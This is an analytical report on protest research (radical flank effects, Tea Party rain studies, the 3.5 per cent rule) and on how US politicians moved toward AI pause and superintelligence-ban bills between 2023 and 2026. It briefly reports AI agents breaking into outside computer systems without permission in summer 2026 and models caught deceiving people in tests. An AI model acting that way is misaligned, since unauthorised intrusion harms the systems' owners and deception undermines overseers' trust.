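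The rise of 2.6 percentage points does not measure the radical flank effect, because everyone in Britain could hear about the protests and there was no comparison group. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. In the earlier report, each one-point increase in awareness went with a 0.09-point increase in support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If both figures are in the survey's original units, greater awareness accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, and roughly two-thirds of the rise had other causes.

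COP27, the United Nations climate conference, is an obvious alternative explanation. It opened the day before the blockade began and ended a week after it. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference may have raised support for Friends of the Earth, but still thinks the protests had their own effect, because awareness of Just Stop Oil predicted warmth towards Friends of the Earth but not support for climate policies. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone who read more environmental news that fortnight could easily have learned about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast.

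Support for climate policies rose between the surveys, but apparently not because of Just Stop Oil. People whose awareness of the group grew most were slightly less likely to have become more supportive, though this could easily be chance. There were also signs of polarisation. Among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for climate policies, and among those who didn't, it went with less. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people, but not in how individuals changed over the fortnight.

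### Why the findings seem to conflict

Two of the three researchers behind the 2022 experiments are also known for warning against radical protest. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, on extreme protest by movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Such protests made people identify less with the movement, which reduced their support for it. The 2022 experiments found the same effect on the group that protested, and the researchers detected the moderates' gain only because they also asked about a second group.

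Much of the disagreement about radical tactics comes from measuring different outcomes. These tactics quite reliably hurt the group that uses them, and may slightly help a moderate group that people can tell apart from it. Their effect on support for the policy is much less clear. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), support for Just Stop Oil's protests fell across three surveys to 18.1 per cent, while support for the climate policies it backed did not fall. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Jarren Nylund and colleagues, who studied 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults, also found dislike for the activists but no detectable harm to the cause. But a preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reports that extreme tactics reduced support for both the movement and climate policies.

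Tactics and settings also differ. Dasch and colleagues cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests that found conservatives expressed more support for the protesters' main policy goals if a mix of violent and nonviolent protests had taken place nearby. They also cite a study from Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for an anti-austerity movement. Other work they mention links radical flanks to a higher risk that governments will repress both radicals and moderates. A survey about sympathy would not measure that risk.

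Another possibility is that only people who already sympathise with a cause distinguish between its factions. In the fracking experiment, a violent flank raised support for the moderates among participants who cared about the environment, but not among the others. The difference between the two sets of participants was not statistically significant, however, so this is only weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, a radical flank would mostly move existing supporters from one organisation to another, which could matter for fundraising but much less to legislators concerned with votes.

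Moderates can also influence the comparison by criticising the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preprint on a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that moderate climate activists won more support when they distanced themselves from radical ones. This is awkward for both groups, because the moderates gain most by publicly condemning people whose help they may need later.

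### A radical demand with moderate tactics

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a radical AI group changes support for a moderate one. The climate and animal rights studies apply only in part, because they mostly found effects of radical tactics rather than radical demands. Most politicians consider PauseAI's demand radical, but the group pursues it through marches, petitions and meetings with lawmakers. Trazzi's hunger strike outside Google DeepMind was unusual, but it didn't harm anyone else or disrupt much, so it doesn't meet Feinberg's definition of extreme protest either.

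The closest match to PauseAI in the 2022 experiments is the group with a radical demand and peaceful tactics. Support for the moderate group in the same movement was slightly higher than when both groups were moderate, at 5.12 against 4.90 for animal rights and 70.2 against 68.4 for climate, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The radical demand most clearly reduced support for the group making it. These results give little support to either the hope that calling for a pause will make AI safety testing more popular or the fear that it will turn the public against testing.

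Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, resembles the radical groups in the experiments more closely. Its blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison. But PauseAI is an imperfect match for the moderate groups that gained support in the experiments, because those groups had mild aims as well as mild tactics.

People also have to know that the groups exist. Even before the M25 blockade, 87 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has been campaigning in Britain for half a century. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish. AI campaigns are newer and smaller, and the groups behind them often appear together. A reader who finds the logos of PauseAI and the American Federation of Teachers on the same declaration has little reason to see one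 as the sensible alternative to the other.

The kind of contrast Simonovits found between policies can still occur without a contrast between groups. A proposed ban on superintelligence might help a testing bill even if nobody could name the organisation behind either.

### Outriders or liabilities

AI safety advocates have argued for years about whether radical groups help moderate ones, mostly without evidence from their own field. Those who think pause campaigners help say that an extreme demand makes strict regulation look like a compromise. Some point to Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025. In 2019 Britain adopted a target of 2050. But ministers had asked their official climate advisers for a review of the country's target in October 2018, shortly before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The protests can't have prompted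 that review, although they may have made its outcome easier to accept.

Critics of radical groups argue that these groups can discredit moderate ones, because policy staff have little time and judge a proposal partly by who else takes it seriously. If an aide first hears about AI safety through a demand to shut down the leading companies' research, the aide may treat the next proposal as coming from the same people. Critics often cite Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They think effective lobbyists in Washington mostly work the opposite way, collecting small wins that are useful in themselves and leave less to ask for next time.

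The published experiments don't refute this, because they tested members of the public who read about two groups in quick succession. By Simpson's own account, tainting is more likely in a situation like that of an aide who hears about a pause in March and sees a testing bill in June. But aides who specialise in technology policy may be better than the public at telling one advocacy group from another. An experiment could settle some of this by showing staff the same modest bill, telling only some of them about a pause campaign beforehand, and varying the time between the campaign and the bill.

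Critics also fear that radical demands provoke opponents who would otherwise have stayed quiet. To show this, they would need evidence that companies and investors organised because of the pause campaign rather than the modest bills. Large AI companies fought California's SB 1047, which asked for nothing close to a pause. This suggests that modest proposals can provoke opposition on their own, at least when they would cost companies something.

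The other way radicals might help is through bargaining, which requires them to cause trouble that somebody will make concessions to end. Militants in the 1960s could do that, but a march of 200 people in San Francisco can't. The pressure would have to come from somewhere else, such as voters or a company's own staff. Many pause campaigners see building that pressure as their real task. They say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with them but could not act without public support. On this view, a pause group is trying to build a constituency for what it actually wants, rather than to make someone else look moderate. Some of its supporters consider a pause the moderate position, given how worried the public already is.

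People also disagree about whether talk of extinction can build that constituency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to warnings about existential risk, and finds little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. If that is right, milder tactics won't solve pause groups' problem, because the message itself is putting people off. But most campaigns have reached only a small part of the public, so the lack of a visible rise in interest is weak evidence about any one of them.

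### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence. No published survey seems to have measured how the episode affected support for either group or for AI regulation.

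Evidence from other movements gives only a rough idea of what to expect. The radicals threw stones in Simpson's study and injured a guard in Dasch's, yet in both cases a peaceful group gained some support. But the participants had just read a clear description of who did what. A news report about a threat by "an AI activist" may not mention that the movement has factions, and most readers wouldn't already know enough to tell them apart. The Austrian result suggests that quick condemnation helps a moderate group if people hear about it. Condemnation might help Stop AI less, since it had to distance itself from one of its own alleged members.

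## What protest does to opinion, votes and legislators

Survey experiments can show what people think of protesters a few minutes after reading about them. Legislators care more about how people will vote in a year or two, and researchers have to use real protests to study that. Their effects are hard to isolate because people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. A county with a large anti-tax protest probably already had many voters who disliked taxes. If its representative later votes for a tax cut, the protest may have had nothing to do with it.

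### Rain as a natural experiment

Some researchers get round this problem by using the weather. Rain keeps people away from rallies, and where it falls doesn't depend on whether a place is turning left or right. If two similar counties plan rallies for the same day and it rains in only one, the dry county will usually have the bigger crowd. Later political differences between the two are then easier to attribute to the rallies.

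*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's spending. Its first large national protests took place on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. The tax deadline set the date, so organisers couldn't choose a day with better weather.

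The researchers classed a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day, which was true of 588 of the 2,758 counties in their data. Because places that are usually wetter in April may also differ politically, the researchers used weather records back to 1980 to compare counties with a similar chance of rain. They also adjusted for region, population, income, race, unemployment and past votes.

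Next, they estimated how much the rain reduced attendance. On average 0.16 per cent of a county's population protested, and rain lowered that by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. Finally, they looked at the elections to the House of Representatives in November 2010. The share of the population who voted Republican was 1.04 points lower where it had rained on the rally. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the number of votes per protester:

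1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The full statistical model gives almost the same answer, so each additional protester went with about 12 more Republican votes.

This division is valid only if rain on the day was unrelated to other causes of the 2010 result and affected that result only by changing the number of protesters. The first condition has reasonable support, because the 2009 rain did not predict how counties had voted in 2008. The second is harder to defend. Rain makes a rally less enjoyable, so the people who come may go home less committed, and newspapers may cover it less. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. If either is true, the rallies still mattered, but 12 votes per protester is too high, because it attributes effects of mood or publicity to crowd size.

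### What the Tea Party rallies changed

The dry counties had about 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers in 2010, and attendance at the next year's rallies was roughly twice as high. Local newspapers in dry areas ran about one more article each on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, equal to 20 to 25 per cent of their usual coverage. In a survey just before the election, strong support for the movement averaged 12 per cent, and it was 5.7 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones. People in dry districts were also more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000. The number of Democratic votes barely changed, so the extra Republican votes probably came mostly from people who would otherwise not have voted.

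Members of Congress changed how they voted before the election. The American Conservative Union scores them from 0 to 100 on how often they vote as it favours. In 2010, members whose districts had no rain during the rallies scored between 3.2 and 4.3 points higher, which is about one extra conservative vote out of 24. This is small compared with the 85-point gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and one member's vote rarely decides whether a bill passes. But the change came from sitting members, under pressure from a movement that barely existed when they were elected.

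Democratic members from dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire. Only about a dozen of the 256 Democrats retired, so that estimate is fragile.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies had these effects because people met there, formed local groups and then tried to persuade their neighbours. Interviews by the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson support this, since many organisers of local groups had first met at a protest. Madestam and colleagues doubt that the main cause was legislators learning from large crowds what their constituents already thought. Good weather can make a crowd larger without any difference in voters' opinions, and the effect on legislators did not fade as other evidence about those opinions came in. Legislators may not have allowed for the weather when judging a crowd, but that would not explain why the effect lasted.

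### How far to trust the rain

Rain falls on whole regions at once, so 588 wet counties are not 588 independent tests. One storm might cross an area that was drifting towards the Democrats anyway. To check how often coincidence could produce their results, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected attendance at the 2009 rallies. Of these dates, 9.1 per cent produced a larger effect on the Republican vote share, in either direction, than the real date did, but only 1 per cent produced a larger effect on attendance.

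The vote result is therefore weaker than it first appears. The case for the rallies' influence depends more on how many outcomes moved in the same direction. With all the outcomes combined, only 2.9 per cent of the other dates produced a larger effect.

The political scientist Jonathan Mellon objects to the method more broadly. He found well over a hundred variables that researchers had linked to the weather, and rain could affect politics through any of them without changing the size of a protest. This problem is serious for studies that use a whole season's rain, which can ruin a harvest, but less so for one wet Wednesday 18 months before an election, although nobody can rule out every other way that day's rain might have affected the vote.

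### Nonviolent and violent protest in the 1960s

The Tea Party rallies were peaceful and mostly drew people who already had considerable political power. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied the harder case of a minority trying to persuade a majority. In work published in 2020, he compared the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential votes of American counties that had a Black-led protest within 100 miles in the previous two years with those of counties that did not. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

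Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. In counties where dry weather made violent protest more likely, the vote shifted away from the Democrats in November by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain had no such relationship with the vote if it fell in the days before the assassination or later in the month, when there were few protests.

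The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. When Wasow compared counties near the violence with similar ones further away, he found a smaller Democratic loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. He used a figure close to this to simulate the election without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won in about 75 per cent of the simulations. The simulations assume that all the votes Humphrey lost because of the violence went to Nixon. Wasow did not use rain to test nonviolent protests, so the finding that they helped the Democrats depends on how well he matched the counties.

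He attributes the opposite effects largely to news coverage. Nonviolent protests coincided with front-page headlines about civil rights, and violent ones with headlines about riots. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on schools, so violence does not always push voters to the right.

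### Fourteen recent waves of protest

Researchers tend to study famous protests, which may be famous because they worked. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, avoided this bias by starting with a record of nearly every American protest from 2017 to 2022, about 110,000 in all. They identified 14 sudden waves of protest, including the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence and the 2019 climate strikes. They then tracked tweets, Google searches and surveys before and after each wave, and compared counties with more protests to counties with fewer.

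Most waves of protest produced a burst of interest online that disappeared within two weeks, but did not detectably change people's views on policy or how they planned to vote. Because the surveys were large (one interviewed about 1,000 people a day), Gethin and Pons could rule out all but small effects in most cases. Even the first Women's March, which drew more than four million people within two weeks, had no consistent effect on attitudes.

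The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Views on racial discrimination became more liberal and support for Donald Trump fell, though even these results depend somewhat on the statistical method. In the revised version of their paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons add that these protests increased legislative activity on racial issues. They suggest that protests have more influence when they break rules, but can cause a backlash if they turn violent. The claim about rule-breaking is hard to test because only one of the 14 waves clearly succeeded.

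It is also unclear how much the protests themselves contributed. Reny and Newman's *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (2021) used weekly surveys to study the same period and, by Gethin and Pons's account, found a large national shift towards liberal racial attitudes that was no greater in places with more protests. Floyd's death, the news coverage and the marches reached the whole country at almost the same time, so any of them could have caused the shift. But King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* describes a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios in which counties with protests moved 1.2 to 1.8 points further towards the Democrats in the 2020 election than similar counties without them.

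The measured effect of a protest may also depend on when the survey is taken. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* reports research in which opinion first moved in a conservative direction, and support for the movement's side grew only by November. A study that ended in the summer would have missed that growth. Some effects could take far longer. Gethin and Pons cite evidence that the first Earth Day, in 1970, increased support for environmental protection decades later, but only among people who had been of school age at the time.

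These findings are closer than they look. *Do Protests Work?*, a review limited to the most rigorous studies, gives a 90 per cent probability that protests work in some contexts, but its author doubts how widely the results apply. Gethin and Pons counted failures as well as successes, so a campaigner planning an ordinary march should probably expect little effect on national opinion. The Tea Party may have done better because its rallies left behind local groups that kept working until the election. Many recent protests have spread through social media, without a union or party to keep people involved afterwards. The comparison is inexact because Gethin and Pons looked for sudden national changes and for differences between counties, so they could have missed a protest that gradually influenced the whole country.

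### Whether policy follows opinion

A protest that changes public opinion still has to change what the government does. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the research in 2003 and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the relationships that researchers had tested, with greater influence on issues the public cared about. An earlier review he wrote with April Linton found that parties, interest groups and social movement organisations affected policy in half the tests or fewer.

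Burstein later argued that the estimates of public opinion's effect on policy were too high. Pollsters ask about prominent issues, where politicians have the most reason to listen to the public. Congress deals with many more proposals on which nobody has measured opinion, or on which most people have none.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interest groups. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They also found that the political system favoured the status quo. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time.

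Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the rest, the affluent got their way only slightly more often, 53 per cent of the time. Omar Bashir added that when two sets of preferences are so similar, the statistical model can't reliably separate their effects and may understate ordinary citizens' influence. Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real influence.

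The critics have the stronger case on whether the public is powerless, because the data can't show that it is. But they have no answer to the advantage of the status quo, which matters a great deal to campaigns to slow AI. In most places, AI companies can already train larger models without permission, so campaigners need a new law, while their opponents only need to block one.

Movements seem to have the most influence at the start of the legislative process. Sarah Soule and Brayden King (2006) studied how American states considered the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes, from 1972 to 1982. Women's organisations had more influence on whether legislators introduced a bill to ratify it than on whether the bill passed. Soule and King attribute this to the higher stakes of a final vote. A legislator can introduce a bill to please a small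 group, knowing it will probably fail. A final vote could change the law, so legislators pay more attention to what their other constituents want.

A bill to pause AI development is therefore weak evidence that a pause is close to becoming law, though it may be good evidence that campaigners have influenced someone. Before endorsements can cascade, one legislator has to be willing to act alone, and a bill gives the others something specific to endorse.

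### Why a large majority can lose

Legislators care less about how many people support a policy than about how many will vote because of it. The latter depends on the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to voters when they choose a candidate.

Suppose 70 per cent of voters in a district want a law to slow AI development and 30 per cent oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs the law gains 1.4 per cent of the electorate. If 10 per cent of the opponents would do the same, perhaps because they work in the industry, the legislator loses 3 per cent and ends up with fewer votes despite taking the popular side.

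A campaign could reverse this result without persuading any opponents. If it raised the share of supporters who vote on the issue from 2 to 5 per cent, a legislator who backed the law would gain 3.5 per cent of voters and lose 3 per cent. If it instead raised the majority from 70 to 75 per cent, but supporters and opponents were each as likely as before to vote on the issue, the legislator would still lose 1 per cent more than they gained. Most polls about AI measure only which side people are on, so they can't show whether politicians risk losing votes over it.

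Public concern about an issue can rise quickly. In December 1962, about 5 per cent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after months of protest in the South, 48 per cent did. The figure then fell almost as fast, but Congress still passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964. This suggests that an issue may not have to remain a top concern for voters until the final vote, at least when party leaders have taken it up by then.

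Protests rarely have this much effect. In the 14 recent waves, more Americans named the protesters' issue as one of the country's top problems after the protests began, but the rise was close to zero for waves that no outside event had set off. Much of the apparent effect may have come from those events rather than the protests. For AI, an accident might raise public concern far more than a march would.

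### The 3.5 per cent rule

Campaigners often say that a movement succeeds once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth then noticed that no campaign had failed if its peak participation reached at least 3.5 per cent of the population. In the United States that would be about 12 million people at once.

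All these campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Mass protest can topple a ruler when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop obeying orders. A movement that wants Congress to regulate AI instead needs legislators to write and pass a bill. An elected government can ignore even a very large march and win the next election.

The rule is also unreliable for the campaigns it does describe. Very few have reached 3.5 per cent, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never did. Some of those that did may have grown so large because people could see that the ruler was about to fall. In 2020 Chenoweth identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the rule as a target, because it only describes past campaigns. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has more recently fallen to its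 lowest in more than a century, according to research by Chenoweth that Gethin and Pons cite.

An AI movement could mobilise 3.5 per cent of the population and fail, or succeed with far fewer people, so the 3.5 per cent rule does not usefully predict whether it will succeed.

### The size of AI protests

AI street protests are tiny compared with any of these. The San Francisco march of 21 March 2026 drew about 200 people and was the largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at "dozens". On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 cities and on college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen of them gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. The walkout was on a Tuesday and the March protest was on a Saturday, so the smaller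 crowd doesn't necessarily mean the movement is shrinking.

| Protest | Approximate number of participants |
|---|---|
| First Women's March, January 2017 | more than 4 million within two weeks |
| Tea Party rallies, April 2009 | 440,000 to 810,000 |
| Smallest waves that Gethin and Pons studied | just under 30,000 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | 200 |
| Freeze AI Now, San Francisco site only, October 2026 | 24 |

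If San Francisco had turned out the same share of its population in March as the average county did for the Tea Party, about 1,300 people would have marched. Even if each AI protester had as much influence as the Tea Party estimate implies, 200 of them would produce about 2,400 votes. That assumption is generous, because Tea Party supporters could vote for a party that broadly agreed with them, while AI campaigners have none. If every site in October had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been only about 1,200.

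The research gives no reason to expect protests this small to measurably affect national opinion or elections. It can't show that they achieved nothing, because nobody has studied protests of this size with these methods, and no survey would detect an effect of a few hundred votes.

The March organisers were mainly trying to reach Anthropic's employees rather than win votes. Michaël Trazzi told Understanding AI, "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible." He thought many of the employees had joined because they expected the company to be careful. There are far fewer employees to reach than voters, and 200 people outside the office are hard for them to miss. Studies of elections don't measure whether this approach works.

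The October walkout fits the research on voters better, because its organisers want federal legislation. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind it, started only in August 2026, but its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, who already know how to organise protesters into groups. If the Tea Party is a good guide, the number of local groups still meeting next spring will matter more than the number of people who protested outside OpenAI.

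## How the acceptable range of AI policy moved from 2023 to 2026

American politicians became much more willing to call for a halt to AI development between 2023 and 2026, but most of the change came in the last few months and on the political left. The street protests were too small to explain the change. Other possible causes are campaigners' open letters, their briefings to legislators, and the break-ins of summer 2026, when AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. The dates of these events and of politicians' statements help to separate the causes.

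The table below lists the main endorsements, of which those by sitting legislators are the best evidence of a shift.

| Date | Who | What they backed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI researchers and executives, including Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treating extinction risk as a global priority |
| September 2025 | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal evaluation of advanced AI |
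| October 2025 | Scientists, former officials and Steve Bannon | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
| March 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez | A moratorium on new data centres |
| July 2026 | Representatives Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Methods for shutting down advanced AI |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Representative Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
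| 16 September 2026 | Senator Warren | A pause on advanced AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Sanders, in a Senate speech | The ban and the pause again, as a response to a "national emergency" |

### From open letters to bills

Washington did not take the first pause letter very seriously. At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite halt to AI development, and people in the room laughed. Daniel Hallin would have placed the idea in the "sphere of deviance", his term for views that journalists treat as unworthy of a hearing. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing at which Sam Altman first testified to Congress. Blumenthal wanted safeguards, but said that the rest of the world was not going to pause.

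In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it asked for no particular policy, the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it, and so could Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. The statement made it more respectable to fear extinction from AI, but not to call for a pause in AI development.

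In September 2025, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a more concrete proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI and recommend federal rules to Congress each year. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a co-sponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Two Republican senators therefore supported federal testing and heavy fines months before the summer's incidents.

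The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence followed in October 2025. Early signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Their support showed that the demand appealed to people with very different politics, but neither was facing election.

Sanders came to the issue mainly through concern about jobs. "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" he asked on CNN in December 2025 (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). In February 2026 he told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026). He introduced his data-centre moratorium bill on 25 March. By late April it had no Senate co-sponsors (Legisletter, *S. 4214*, 2026).

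OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. On 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their plan for a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

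On 15 September the Future of Life Institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke to several hundred people. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to slow AI down and wanted Trump to act alone. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which would make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. The next day Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI.

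### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. Its sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's definition, a court could have decided that the ban applied to a model already on the market.

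By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains to count as superintelligence, according to the sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints. A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities. The new threshold is still lower than the Future of Life Institute's, which requires a system to far outperform every human at almost everything. The announcement doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of an average person or an expert, and companies could reach those two levels years apart.

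Another part of the bill, a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", might matter sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so the provision's reach would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted it. Casar particularly wanted to stop AI from building more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

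The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust each year. This is close to the 2023 letter's threshold of GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained with about twice as many operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Other proposals often treat development and release separately.

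The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.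 Some people in the technology industry told Casar that a compulsory American pause should wait for such an agreement.

### A shift mainly among Democrats

Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, introduced the Senate version on 23 September. Casar introduced the House version the next day, and *The Standard* lists Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among its original sponsors. Neither *The Standard* nor Roll Call names a Republican backer in Congress. Sanders, Casar and Ansari all hold safe seats, so their support is weak evidence that voters elsewhere would tolerate the bill.

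William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, took more of a risk. In August he won the Democratic nomination for a Republican-held House seat in Michigan, and in September, two months before the election, he called for a pause on developing AI models and building data centres. But he made his name by campaigning against data centres, so he isn't typical of candidates in competitive seats.

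More cautious Democrats moved too. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. The following week, Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI. Both are potential presidential candidates, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a rush of such proposals. Progressives want the party's presidential hopefuls to make the ban a priority, according to Semafor's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026), but neither Newsom's order nor Moore's plan commits them to it.

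Republicans in Congress mostly backed milder measures, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises. Moran's kill-switch bill is one. Mike Lawler of New York is a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency develop ways to track and control AI agents. Jay Obernolte of California introduced the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is much narrower than a general pause, but it means a Republican has proposed letting the federal government stop a company from developing AI.

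A Republican who went further would have to contradict Trump, who dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax" and told the United Nations on 22 September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He seemed to be using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but he was clearly rejecting restrictions. Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

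Bannon can call for a slowdown because he doesn't need Trump's endorsement in a primary. His support may make the idea more familiar to Republican voters, but so far it has not led Republican legislators to support the bill. The acceptable range now differs by party. A progressive Democrat can propose a ban on superintelligence, while a Republican can propose audits, a shutdown mechanism or perhaps an emergency halt.

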